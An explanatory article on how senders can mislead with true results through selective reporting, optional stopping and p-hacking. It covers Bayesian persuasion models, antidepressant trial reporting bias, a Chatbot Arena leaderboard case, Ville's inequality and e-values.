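# Strategic experimentation, optional stopping and the selective reporting of true results

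## How can someone mislead by reporting only true results?

Selective reporting means showing some true results and withholding others, which can leave the audience with a mistaken belief. Statisticians know it as a source of bias in published research. Economists model it as a game between someone who gathers evidence and someone who must decide what to conclude from it.

For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, had three placebo-controlled trials of the antidepressant bupropion on file, but journals published only one. Trinquart, Abbé and Ravaud (2012) compared the published and unpublished results in *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials*. In the published trial, bupropion beat placebo by 0.27 standard deviations on a depression scale. The combined advantage was 0.14 in the two unpublished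 trials (95% interval from just below zero to 0.30) and 0.17 across all three. Bupropion still looks better than placebo on the full record, but a doctor who relied on the journals would have overestimated its benefit by more than half.

In the simplest case, a firm runs three trials and shows only the one that worked. The firm is the sender. It wants a claim accepted, and it can withhold results but not falsify them. The receiver sees what the sender reports, knows what the sender wants, and decides whether to accept the claim. Each result is verifiable, meaning that the receiver can check it once the sender shows it, but the receiver cannot check whether other results exist. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender who can credibly disclose any outcome but cannot prove that nothing is missing.

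### Lying and omitting

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes a true message from the whole truth. A message with an accepted meaning corresponds to a set of possible states of the world. It is true if the actual state is in that set and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth only if the set contains no other states. Suppose the first trial worked and the second and third failed. The message "the first trial worked" is true, but it is not the whole truth because it also fits a state in which all three worked.

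Sobel treats deception separately because it depends on what the audience comes to believe. A sender deceives by choosing a message that leaves the receiver further from the truth than some other available message would have. A true statement can do this even when the receiver fully understands the sender's strategy, because knowing how someone behaves in general does not reveal what they are withholding in a particular case.

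Real misreporting sometimes includes false statements. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review article claimed that three well-designed studies had shown controlled-release paroxetine to be effective against panic disorder. The FDA's statistical review had found one study strongly positive, one non-significant on its main outcome and one clearly negative. Researchers use models of selective disclosure, which rule out such misdescription by assumption, to study how much a sender can achieve without it.

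### What one honest trial is worth

Suppose the receiver gives the claim a prior probability of 0.3 and accepts it if the posterior, the probability after seeing the report, is at least 0.5. A trial comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the claim is true (its power, β) and 0.2 if it is false (its false-positive rate, α). Many textbooks instead use β for the chance of missing a true effect, which is one minus the power.

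Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Suppose the sender runs a single trial and would report the result either way. A favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The posterior odds are then 12/7, which is a probability of 12/19, or 0.632, and the receiver accepts. An unfavorable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 and lowers the probability to 0.097. The receiver needs a probability of at least 0.5, or odds of at least 1, and so accepts any report with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 or more.

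The firm with three trials has one success and two failures. If each outcome depends only on whether the claim is true, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/4, so a receiver who sees the complete record assigns the claim a probability of 0.097, the same as after a single failure. A receiver who sees only the success and thinks it was the only trial assigns a probability of 0.632. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, call this the naive belief, meaning the belief of a receiver who assumes the sender has disclosed everything. A receiver who suspects hidden failures will assign a lower probability than 0.632, by an amount that depends on how many trials the sender may have run.

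### The best experiment designed in advance

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows what a sender can gain without hiding any results, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability rises to 0.5 or above. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what kind of investigation to run, but the judge knows exactly what he chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full.

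An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation doubles that rate. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so in 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent, so the probability of a guilty finding is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. That finding has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7) = 7/3, which is just enough to raise the probability the judge assigns to guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, the level at which she convicts. Half of the people she convicts are innocent. The judge knows this, and also knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

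He cannot do better than 60%, because a Bayesian receiver's posteriors must average to the prior. In the single honest trial above, the receiver ends at 0.632 with probability 0.38 and at 0.097 with probability 0.62, which averages to 0.3. If the receiver accepts with probability q, the posterior is at least 0.5 with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so its average is at least 0.5q. That average must equal 0.3, so q is at most 0.6. The optimal design reaches this limit by leaving the judge barely persuaded when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

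What this costs the receiver is easy to compute if, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| What the receiver sees | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0% | 70% |
| One trial with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 | 38% | 80% |
| The truth | 30% | 100% |
| The sender's best experiment | 60% | 70% |

The sender's favorite experiment is informative, and the receiver is right to act on it, but the receiver decides no better than they would without evidence, so the entire benefit goes to the sender.

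The commitment payoff is the most a sender can obtain by designing one public experiment in advance and always reporting its outcome. If acceptance is worth V to the sender, this payoff is 0.6V here, ignoring the cost of the experiment. It is the natural benchmark for every weaker form of honesty. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, separate the commitment into three parts: the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran, the sender discloses everything learned, and the sender cannot fabricate. Under selective reporting, only the third part holds. The judge trusts a guilty finding partly because she would have heard about an innocent one. If the prosecutor can hide an innocent finding and investigate again, the same guilty finding is weaker evidence.

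### p-values and the 5% threshold

In research, the receiver's rule for acceptance often involves a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For a single planned test, this sets the false-positive rate at 5%, so if a drug does nothing, about one such test in twenty will still come out significant.

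The probability that a claim is false depends on the prior and the power as well as the p-value, though people often mistake the p-value for that probability. If the claim has a prior probability of 0.3 and the test has a power of 0.8, learning that the test was significant at the 5% level gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. This raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.87, leaving a 13% chance that it is false.

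Even this calculation is valid only if the test was the only one, or if the reader would have seen the others. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the problem of unseen results the file drawer problem. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes his worst case, in which the journals contain the 5% of studies that produced false positives and the other 95% go unseen. Every p-value in those journals could be correct even though every conclusion was wrong.

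### Four choices open to a truthful sender

The sender's first choice is when to stop collecting data. A researcher who checks the data after every twenty patients and stops once the result looks good is practising optional stopping, which means deciding whether to continue after seeing the results so far. This can benefit the sender even if every observation is reported. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to earlier work by Brocas and Carrillo (2007) on a sender who gains by controlling a sequence of public signals. Choosing when to stop a run of public trials is a way of designing an experiment and is subject to the same averaging constraint.

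The sender can also choose which trials to report. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* tracked 105 antidepressant trials through FDA files and found that journals had published 98% of those the FDA considered positive and 48% of the rest. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found seven trials of vilazodone in the FDA's files, two positive and five negative, but only the two positive ones in journals. The drug's estimated effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. The gap almost closed when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but that comparison favors the drug, since the FDA chooses those doses largely because they succeeded in trials.

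AI developers have also been able to publish only their best scores on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could affect a score, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The site's operator objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance. The operator's better argument is that votes arriving after release gradually remove the advantage, which it estimated at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also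 denied that the policy was secret or reserved for favored companies. When a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it planned to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

Within a single trial, the sender can choose which observations to show. A review of antidepressants described in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* found that the published analyses mostly left out patients who had dropped out, some because the drug was not helping or was making them ill. The analyses that the law required companies to send to regulators included those patients. Both sets of figures came from real patients, but the published ones described the people for whom treatment had gone well enough to continue.

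The last choice is the specification, one complete set of analytical decisions about outcome, sample, controls and statistical model. Trying several and reporting one because of the result it gave is specification search, or p-hacking. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine show that this takes little concealment. The FDA judged both negative. According to Turner and colleagues, the company had planned to carry forward the last recorded score of each patient who dropped out. The published article pooled the two trials and handled dropouts with a different statistical model, and the combined result was significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, the effect was 0.10 with a p-value of 0.27, so pooling alone would not have made the result significant. The article did print the separate, non-significant results, starting on the fifth page of its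 results section.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A suspicious receiver can respond by treating silence as bad news. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces this argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it separately in 1981. Suppose the receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender withholds. A sender with an excellent record will then show it. Those who stay silent are now a worse group on average, so the best of them also gains by disclosing, and so on until only the sender with the worst record has nothing to gain. Economists call this unraveling, and where it works, senders gain nothing from being free to withhold results. A receiver who knows that the firm ran three trials and sees one success will count the other two as failures, arrive at 0.097 and refuse.

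Unraveling requires the receiver to know that the sender has something to withhold. Ali and colleagues note that it can fail if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has more evidence, if disclosure is costly, or if the receiver is naive. People reading research usually don't know whether the researchers have more evidence. The value of a true result therefore depends on whether the receiver can see or infer how many attempts the sender made.

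A trial can be public to one receiver, who automatically sees that it exists and how it turned out, but hidden from another, who learns of it only if the sender reports it. The FDA receives the protocol of a premarketing trial before the trial begins, so it knew of all seven vilazodone studies. A psychiatrist who searched the journals would have found two successful studies and no sign of the other five.

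## If every trial is public, what does the sender gain by choosing when to stop?

When every trial is public, the sender can hide nothing, and sender and receiver always hold the same belief. But the sender still decides whether to run another trial. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *A Theory of Influence*, showed that if trials are free, choosing when to stop can by itself be worth as much to the sender as designing the best possible experiment in advance. The journal version is *Influence through ignorance* (2007).

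In one of their examples, a committee chair keeps a discussion going until the members lean the way the chair wants, then calls a vote. The members have heard everything the chair has heard.

If a firm's first trial succeeds, the receiver's belief rises from 0.3 to 0.632, which is enough for acceptance. A second success would raise it to 0.873 but gain the firm nothing. A failure, which has a 42% chance, would return it to 0.3 and lose the acceptance, so the firm stops. If the first trial fails instead, the firm loses nothing by running another.

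The receiver understands all this but learns nothing from the sender's decision to stop. A receiver can suspect that a withheld result was bad, but nobody knows how a trial that was never run would have turned out. Stopping is uninformative only because Brocas and Carrillo's sender has no private knowledge. If the firm's chemists had undisclosed doubts about the drug, its decision to stop testing could be evidence too.

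The sender also stays ignorant, which can be dangerous. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release about the research, gives the example of Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Five years after the drug's launch, a Merck-funded study of whether Vioxx helped against colon polyps showed a significantly higher risk of heart attacks. The release gives no evidence that Merck had avoided earlier trials for fear of what they might show.

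### Why stopping can match the best design

The averaging constraint on a single trial also holds for every later one. At each point, the average of the receiver's possible beliefs after the next trial equals their current belief, so the sequence of beliefs is a martingale. Because a probability always stays between 0 and 1, no stopping rule can change the average final belief.

Now suppose each trial is so small that the sender can stop the belief almost exactly where they like. They stop when it reaches an upper level a or a lower level b. If q is the chance of reaching a first, the average final belief is qa + (1 − q)b, which must equal the prior p. Solving for q gives:

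q = (p − b)/(a − b)

The sender wants to maximize q, provided that the receiver accepts at a. Raising a above 0.5 only lowers q, so the sender chooses a = 0.5. Lowering b raises q. With a prior of 0.3, a sender who gives up at b = 0.2 wins acceptance a third of the time, and one who gives up at b = 0.1 wins it half the time. A sender who never gives up has b = 0 and q = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is the commitment payoff when acceptance is worth 1.

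Brocas and Carrillo also show that a true claim reaches a with probability qa/p and a false one with probability q(1 − a)/(1 − p). With b = 0, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7, the same as the chances of a guilty finding in the prosecutor's best investigation, so the receiver again gains nothing from the evidence.

Strictly, b = 0 is a limit, because no finite run of noisy trials can prove a claim false. A sender whose evidence never reaches 0.5 therefore keeps testing forever.

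The law made the prosecutor report his findings, but no such law is needed here because every trial is public. The sender also doesn't need to promise to follow the stopping rule, because they have nothing to lose from another trial below 0.5 and nothing to gain from one at 0.5.

The sender gains from choosing when to stop only if the receiver's response is not simply proportional to the probability that the claim is true, as when the receiver accepts at a threshold. An investor who paid in proportion to that probability would pay the same amount on average whatever the sender did. Brocas and Carrillo's receiver has a middle option between yes and no, which can lead the sender to stop on bad news. Suppose a regulator would approve a drug for a few patients at beliefs between 0.2 and 0.5, and fully at 0.5 or above, and the belief has fallen to 0.2. If the firm continues, the belief reaches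 0.5 before 0 with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and otherwise the firm ends with nothing. The firm therefore stops if limited approval is worth more than 40% of full approval.

### Trials that move the belief too far

The trials in the running example are not small. A favorable result and an unfavorable one cancel out, so the belief depends only on how many more favorable results there are than unfavorable ones. The receiver accepts once there is one more, and the sender keeps running trials until then.

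If the claim is true, favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones in the long run, and the sender is certain to get one ahead at some point. If the claim is false, call the chance of ever getting one ahead h. The first trial succeeds with probability 0.2. With probability 0.8 it fails, and the sender must then gain one step twice, which has probability h². So:

h = 0.2 + 0.8h²

The solutions are 1 and 1/4, and the answer is 1/4 because a sender who loses four trials in five cannot be sure of ever getting ahead. The overall chance of acceptance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.475.

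This is better for the sender than a single trial, which wins acceptance 38% of the time, but it falls short of 60% because the belief jumps from 0.3 to 0.632 when 0.5 would have been enough. With a = 0.632 and b = 0, the formula above also gives q = 0.475. Because of the overshoot, the receiver in this example also gains from the sender's freedom to keep trying, and decides correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 80% after a single trial. Most of the sender's gain comes from the first few extra trials. The chance of acceptance is already 44.1% with at most three trials and 46.0% with at most five.

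Brocas and Carrillo find that the accuracy of each trial does not affect the sender's chances, but they get this result by allowing the lead to take fractional values. When the lead must be a whole number, as it is with actual trials, accuracy matters a good deal.

| False-positive rate and power | Lead needed | Belief at acceptance | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
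| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.794 | 37.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.632 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 1 | 0.500 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 5 | 0.539 | 55.7% | 74.3% |

The test in the third row has a likelihood ratio of exactly 7/3, so one success raises the belief to exactly 0.5, and the sender gets the full commitment payoff. A sender with a more accurate test therefore has a reason to make it less accurate. If a public device flipped one result in six at random before anyone saw it, the test in the second row would become equivalent to the one in the third, and the chance of acceptance would rise from 47.5% to 60%.

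### When trials cost money

A sender who pays for trials gives up at some point. Suppose each trial in the running example costs c and acceptance is worth V. If c is above 0.38V, the sender never starts. If c is between about 0.078V and 0.38V, they run one trial and give up if it fails. If c is between about 0.019V and 0.078V, they continue after a first failure and give up when failures outnumber successes by two. In that range, they run 1.9 trials on average and win acceptance 45.2% of the time.

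Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, solve this problem for a continuous flow of evidence that drifts upward if the claim is true and downward if it is false. They start from the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 analysis of someone who pays for data and must decide when to stop collecting it. Wald's decision-maker continues while their belief in the claim lies between two levels, accepts the claim at the upper level and rejects it at the lower one. Henry and Ottaviani divide these roles between a sender, who pays for the research, and a receiver, who makes the decision. Both also prefer earlier payoffs.

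If the sender can request approval only once, they stop when the belief reaches the point where the receiver is indifferent, which is 0.5 in the running example. They give up when the belief falls so low that the expected cost of continuing outweighs the chance of reaching that point. As costs and impatience approach zero, this lower belief also falls to zero, and the sender's payoff approaches the commitment payoff.

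Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information*, work out what it costs to get close to that payoff. They prove two things about a claim that is either true or false. A person who watches a continuous flow of evidence can reach any spread of final beliefs that averages to the prior, just by choosing when to stop. And the expected cost depends only on that spread, so two stopping rules that lead to the same final beliefs cost the same on average. If every hour of research costs the same, the expected cost is proportional to the average increase, from prior to posterior, in

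L(x) = x ln(x/(1 − x)) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x)

where x is the belief. L is zero at 0.5 and grows without limit as x approaches 0 or 1. This gives the following costs for a sender who starts at 0.3 and stops on reaching 0.5.

| Belief at which the sender gives up | Chance of acceptance | Expected cost (giving up at 0.1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 59.2% | 2.8 |
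| 0.001 | 59.9% | 4.5 |
| 0 | 60.0% | Infinite |

A sender who continues until 0.001 instead of stopping at 0.01 spends about 60% more to gain 0.7 percentage points. Almost any cost will therefore deter them from pursuing the last part of the commitment payoff.

Morris and Strack's result means that economists can replace a sequence of decisions about whether to continue with a single purchase of information at the right price, or do the reverse. Information bought in a single purchase is commonly priced by how much it reduces entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Morris and Strack show that this is equivalent to sampling that gets cheaper as the belief nears certainty, so that even complete certainty has a finite price. They think this may suit the effort of paying attention, but find it less natural for gathering physical evidence. A clinical trial, for example, does not get cheaper to run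 as the doctors become surer of the answer.

Adding noise to the evidence helped the sender when trials were coarse, but it does not help when evidence arrives continuously and the cost of time is convex, meaning that each further hour costs at least as much as the one before. The sender can produce any spread of final beliefs that noise would allow by using the clean evidence and choosing when to stop. Noise makes each hour less informative, so producing the same spread with noise takes longer and costs more. The sender therefore does best to add no noise and persuade only by choosing when to stop.

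### Who sets the standard

So far, the receiver has accepted as soon as the belief reached 0.5. A receiver who can ask for more evidence would rather wait, because the sender pays for the research. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and match them loosely to the history of American drug regulation.

| Arrangement | Belief needed for approval | When the sender gives up | Rough US parallel |
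|---|---|---|---|
| The sender makes one request, take it or leave it | Lowest | Latest | Before the 1938 drug law |
| The receiver can keep asking for more | Highest | Earliest | After the 1938 law |
| The receiver commits to a standard in advance | In between | In between | After the 1962 amendments |

In the last row, the regulator uses its power to commit to be lenient, and the running example shows why this can help it. Suppose each trial costs 0.2V. If the receiver will accept after one success, the sender runs a trial, because a 38% chance of V is worth more than 0.2V. The receiver then decides correctly 80% of the time. But once the trial has succeeded, the receiver is tempted to hold out for a lead of two, since the sender would now find it worthwhile to continue. A sender who foresees this never starts, because the chance of getting two ahead is too small to cover the cost. The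 receiver then has no evidence and decides correctly 70% of the time. Both would be better off if the receiver could promise in advance to accept one success.

Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that both sides are at least as well off when the receiver commits to a standard as when neither side can commit. They consider only fixed standards, but they describe McClellan's (2017) finding that the best policy starts with a fixed standard and gradually lowers it if bad news would otherwise make the sender quit.

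Henry and Ottaviani reach a more debatable conclusion about the first arrangement, in which the sender has the most power. It is the worst arrangement for society if research is free and nobody minds waiting, because a receiver who sets the standard can hold out for the truth. If research is expensive enough, it has the highest total payoff, because the sender gives up too early under every arrangement and a strict standard makes this worse. But that total includes what the company gains from approval, even when the drug is bad. Under this arrangement in their model, patients get nothing from the research, because approval comes at the point where patients are indifferent between approval and rejection, so someone who cared only about patients would have no reason to prefer it.

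### When stopping falls short of design

Morris and Strack's equivalence can fail when there are more than two possibilities. A drug might be harmful, useless, mildly effective or very effective. Everything a continuous flow of evidence reveals about the drug can be summarized in two numbers, the length of the research so far and the running total. But a belief about four possibilities takes three numbers to describe, so some beliefs can't result from any amount of sampling, even though a sender who could design any experiment might want one of them.

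The receiver may also refuse to wait. In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024) give the prosecutor an impatient jury that can decide at any time, and suppose that he benefits from a long trial as well as from a conviction. The prosecutor's best one-shot investigation leaves the jury no better off, so the jury has no reason to sit through a slow version of it. To keep the jurors listening, he has to promise them more information than he would need just to persuade them. He can choose any flow of evidence, so only the jury constrains him. Koh and colleagues show that he still doesn't need to bind himself to later stages of the investigation, because there is always an optimal plan that he will want to carry out when the time comes.

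A receiver who can investigate independently limits the sender more directly. Brocas and Carrillo let the receiver pay to learn the truth. In the running example, suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the receiver and learning the truth costs 0.2. A receiver who would otherwise accept at a belief of 0.5 now prefers to pay for the truth. The sender has to raise the belief to 0.8, where the receiver is just willing to accept without checking, and the chance of acceptance falls from 60% to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. The receiver decides correctly 92.5% of the time and never pays for the check. As checking gets cheaper, the sender's chance falls toward 30%, the share of claims that are true. According to USC, Brocas and Carrillo also found that competition between sources of information weakens the sender's influence and sometimes removes it.

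Brocas and Carrillo show that the argument can hold even if the sender sees the results in private. Their sender gathers evidence privately and then reports a range that must contain their true belief. The receiver assumes the lowest value in the range, so the sender gains nothing by being vague, and the outcome is the same as with public trials. But such a report rules out more than a selection of true results can. A firm that shows one genuine success has not shown that its successes outnumber its failures by one, because it may be hiding two failures. According to Henry and Ottaviani, private results lead to the same outcome as public ones only if the receiver can see how long the research lasted.

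## Does stopping when the data look good distort the evidence?

Stopping when the data look good makes a fixed test err more often, but it doesn't change the evidence the complete data provide about the claim. Both points appear in the running example, where firms test 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true. Each firm either runs a single trial or continues until successes outnumber failures by one.

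| | One trial | Stop when one ahead |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 240 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| False claims accepted | 140 of 700 | 175 of 700 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Optional stopping raises the chance of accepting a false claim from 20% to 25%. But a receiver who ignores the stopping rule and applies Bayes' rule to the results will assign each accepted claim a probability of 0.632, which is correct in both columns.

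### Why the stopping rule cancels

Suppose a firm reports one failure followed by two successes. This record has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4. That ratio is the same whether the firm planned three trials or planned to stop as soon as it was ahead.

In general, the probability of a record is the probability of its results multiplied by the probability that the firm would continue after each earlier result and stop after the last. If the firm decides using only the results in the record, or by tossing a coin, the second probability is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels from the likelihood ratio. It does not cancel if the firm stops because of something it leaves out of the report, such as a side study that went badly.

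The likelihood principle generalizes this. It holds that the evidence data provide about the hypotheses in a statistical model depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. It implies the stopping rule principle, which Edwards and colleagues stated in 1963. Under that principle, n observations provide the same evidence whether or not the researcher planned to take exactly n. The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects both principles. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, also points out that some Bayesians use default priors that depend on the design of the experiment, in which case the stopping rule matters.

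A p-value violates the likelihood principle because it depends on results that did not occur. For the record above, the p-value is the probability of doing at least as well if the claim is false, and it varies with the firm's stopping plan even though the results are the same. If the firm planned three trials, doing at least as well means getting at least two successes, which has a probability of 0.104. If it planned to stop once ahead, doing at least as well means getting ahead by the third trial, which has a probability of 0.232.

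Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that anyone who accepts certain principles popular with users of p-values must also accept the likelihood principle. Mayo published a criticism of his argument in 2014, but it has not settled the matter. She writes in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) that the statistician Little seems unconvinced by her criticism.

### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

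Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug, checks the data at regular intervals and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false positive is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied this problem in 1969. McPherson returned to it in 1974 and found that ten looks raise the rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten separate experiments would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, but successive looks share much of their data, so they tend to agree.

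A researcher who can keep adding data and retesting without limit is certain to get a false positive. Once the dataset has grown a hundredfold, the original observations make up only 1% of it, so the new test has a nearly fresh 5% chance of being significant. With endless such chances, one test will eventually come out significant, although this may take an absurd amount of data.

The usual remedy is to set a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% would keep the overall error rate at 5% over ten looks. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe a more flexible method called alpha spending, in which a function chosen in advance determines how much of the 5% the trial may use by each stage. Mayo and other defenders of error rates therefore object to stopping early only when researchers then calculate the p-value as if the sample size had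 been fixed.

### A limit on misleading evidence

Likelihood ratios are much harder to inflate. If the claim is false, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however long the sender keeps collecting data. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

This bound follows from the probabilities of the records that end when the likelihood ratio first reaches k. Each of these records is at least k times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. No two of them can occur together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 if the claim is true, and therefore to at most 1/k if it is false.

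In the running example, the receiver accepts at a likelihood ratio of 7/3, so the probability of accepting a false claim is at most 3/7, or 43%. The actual probability is lower, at 25%, because the first step ahead takes the likelihood ratio straight from 1 to 4. The limit for k = 4 is 1/4, which matches the actual probability exactly.

The missing amount has a formula. As de la Peña, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, show, three quantities add up to 1 when the evidence is a likelihood ratio:

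- k times the probability of reaching k if the claim is false
- the average overshoot beyond k if the claim is false, counting zero when the ratio never reaches k
- the probability of never reaching k if the claim is true

Here the first is 7/3 × 1/4 = 0.583, the second is (4 − 7/3) × 1/4 = 0.417, and the third is zero, so overshoot accounts for the whole gap. Evidence that arrives in tiny steps has no overshoot, so the chance of a false claim can reach the full 3/7. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as "quite tight" in practice. That description is reasonable for a long series of small observations, but not for trials as decisive as these.

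The limit gets stricter as the receiver demands stronger evidence. To raise the receiver's belief from 0.3 to 0.95, the sender needs a likelihood ratio of about 44, and a sender whose claim is false has at most a 2.3% chance of ever reaching it.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Critics of Bayesian statistics have argued that a patient researcher can still be sure of leading a Bayesian to a false belief. In an example Peter Armitage gave in 1962, the Bayesian starts with a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over every possible size of effect, positive or negative, without limit. If the estimate is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the Bayesian will be 97.5% sure that the effect is positive. Even if there is no effect, a researcher who keeps sampling is certain to get an estimate that far from zero in one direction or the other.

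Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined in 1996 when this can happen. Ordinarily it can't, because posteriors must average to the prior, the same constraint that kept the prosecutor from winning every case. The result also holds for an onlooker who accepts the same statistical model but starts from a different prior.

The exceptions occur when the prior is not countably additive. Countable additivity means that the probability that any one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. A flat prior over an unlimited range breaks this rule. It gives zero probability to an effect between 0 and 1, between 1 and 2, and so on for every such interval, but a probability of 1 to the effect being in one of them. Posteriors then need not average to the prior, and a foregone conclusion becomes possible.

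Replacing the flat prior with a bell curve does not fully answer Armitage. A bell curve gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, so a Bayesian who uses one can be right on average over the prior and still be sure to go wrong when there is no effect. Jerome Cornfield answered in 1966 that anyone worried about that case should give it some probability. If a Bayesian gives "no effect" a prior probability of 0.5, the researcher needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to make the Bayesian 95% sure of an effect. If there is no effect, the chance of ever reaching that ratio is at most 1/19, or 5.3%.

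Mayo replies that putting so much probability on a single value favors that value. If the remaining probability is spread over many large effects, the data can be statistically significant and still favor "no effect". She also argues that the 1/k limit applies only to a choice between two exact hypotheses, both named in advance, one of which must be true. This is too narrow, because the proof above also works if the alternative is a weighted average of many possible effects, and it doesn't require the alternative to be true.

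But the researcher does have to fix the alternative in advance. Suppose they instead compare "no effect" with whatever effect best fits the data. For an estimate z standard errors from zero, the likelihood ratio is exp(z²/2), which is 6.8 when z is 1.96. If there is no effect, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 6.8 to 15% for a fixed alternative, but this researcher is certain to reach it with unlimited sampling.

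Mayo's main objection does not depend on the prior. She holds that data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Checking the data ten times without correction reduces the chance of detecting that a drug is useless from 95% to 81%, and she thinks that weakens the evidence whatever the likelihood ratio. A receiver who trusts the prior and the model does not need this extra requirement, as the 63.2% in the table shows. The requirement is more appealing when people can't agree on a prior, because an error rate can be guaranteed without one.

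### Betting against a hypothesis

E-values provide such a guarantee without requiring a fixed sample size. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis (the hypothesis being tested) is true. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis at fair or worse odds.

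In the running example, the null hypothesis is that the claim is false, so that each trial succeeds with probability 0.2. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes everything on each trial. A success multiplies the money by 4 and a failure divides it by 4. The bet is fair under the null hypothesis, since 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1. Suppose the results are two successes, a failure and two more successes:

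$1 → $4 → $16 → $4 → $16 → $64

By Ville's inequality, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20 if the null hypothesis is true. A test that rejects the null hypothesis at $20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the total. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. This gambler passes $20 on the fifth trial. If the firm had stopped after the second trial with $16, another laboratory could have continued from there. It could even have used the earlier results to choose its bets, as long as each new bet had no expected profit under the null hypothesis, given those results.

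In this example the winnings are the likelihood ratio, but e-values also work when the null hypothesis covers many possibilities. If the null hypothesis is that the success rate p is at most 0.2, the same bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.25 + 3.75p on average, which is never more than 1. The gambler doesn't need a believable alternative either. Chugg and colleagues describe testing whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with the program zip. Each bit saved doubles the e-value against randomness, though nobody thinks zip describes how the string arose.

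*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds for every stopping rule because the gambler can't go into debt. With unlimited credit, a gambler could double the stake after every loss and be sure of finishing ahead.

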